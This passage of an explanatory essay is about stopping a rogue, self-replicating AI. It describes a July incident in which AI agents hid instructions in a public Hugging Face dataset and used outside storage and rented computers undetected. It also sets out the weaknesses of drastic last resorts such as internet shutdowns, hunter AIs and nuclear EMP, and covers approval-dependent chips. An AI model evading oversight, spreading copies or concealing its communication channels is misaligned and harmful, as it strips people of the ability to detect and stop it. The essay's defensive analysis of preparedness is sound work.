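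The July attack gives some idea of the difficulty. The agents used a storage account at one company and a customer's rented computer at another, and they passed instructions through an ordinary public dataset on Hugging Face. The owners of all three services could have cut the agents off if they had known about them. Agents had been using the storage account since 9 July, but OpenAI identified it only after the alarm on 19 July. These agents still depended on one developer, so somebody could eventually trace everything back to OpenAI. To trace an independent rogue AI, investigators would have to go through providers in several countries, some of which might be slow to help or refuse.

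Cloud providers could prepare now by agreeing on whom to call, what evidence would justify suspending an account, and how to preserve records when suspending it. They could also check more carefully who is renting large numbers of AI chips. These measures would close off the easiest source of computing power and slow the growth that large-scale replication depends on, but they would not stop an AI running on hardware it had bought through a front company.

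If all of that failed, governments might consider much more drastic measures. Michael Vermeer, who led RAND's study of extinction, examined three in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025). The table outlines their main difficulties.

| Last resort | Why it might not work | What it would cost |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a specialised AI to hunt the rogue one or take over its computing power | The rogue AI might be more capable, or might adapt | The hunter could damage other systems or get out of control itself |
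| Shutting down the internet worldwide | Thousands of independent networks make it up, with no single switch, and copies on isolated machines would keep running | Payments, hospitals, supply chains and emergency communications all rely on it |
| Disabling electronics with nuclear explosions at high altitude | The effects are uncertain, and protected computers might survive | Long blackouts that could kill many people, and a risk that another country would mistake the explosions for an attack |

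None of these would reliably remove an AI that had already spread around the world. Two of them would also disable much of what people need to organise a response. For example, a government that shut down the internet to stop a rogue AI would make it harder to tell power-station workers what was happening, or to check whether the shutdown had worked.

Governments would hesitate to order a worldwide shutdown because the cost is so high. Nobody would order one over an agent that had stolen some passwords, and by the time the danger was obvious enough to justify it, the AI might have spread too far. If 1,000 copies doubled every month, there would be 8,000 after three months of international argument. Almost all of the response time would be spent deciding whether to act.

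The group behind *AI 2027* runs exercises in which participants act out a crisis of this kind, playing the American president, the head of an AI company or the AI itself. Adler, who once worked at OpenAI, described playing the AI in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. The game illustrates the decision well because the player acting as president must choose between a certain loss now and a disputed danger later, while the AI player benefits from prolonging the dispute. It isn't evidence of what real leaders or AI systems would do, since the players and organisers make up how both behave.

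Buterin's proposal for chips that stop working without regular approval would be a far less destructive last resort. It could shut down hidden AI chips as well as known ones, and it would leave hospitals and telephones running. But it would work only on chips made with the mechanism, so a rogue AI could keep using older ones. Manufacturers would have to start building it in years before anyone needed it.
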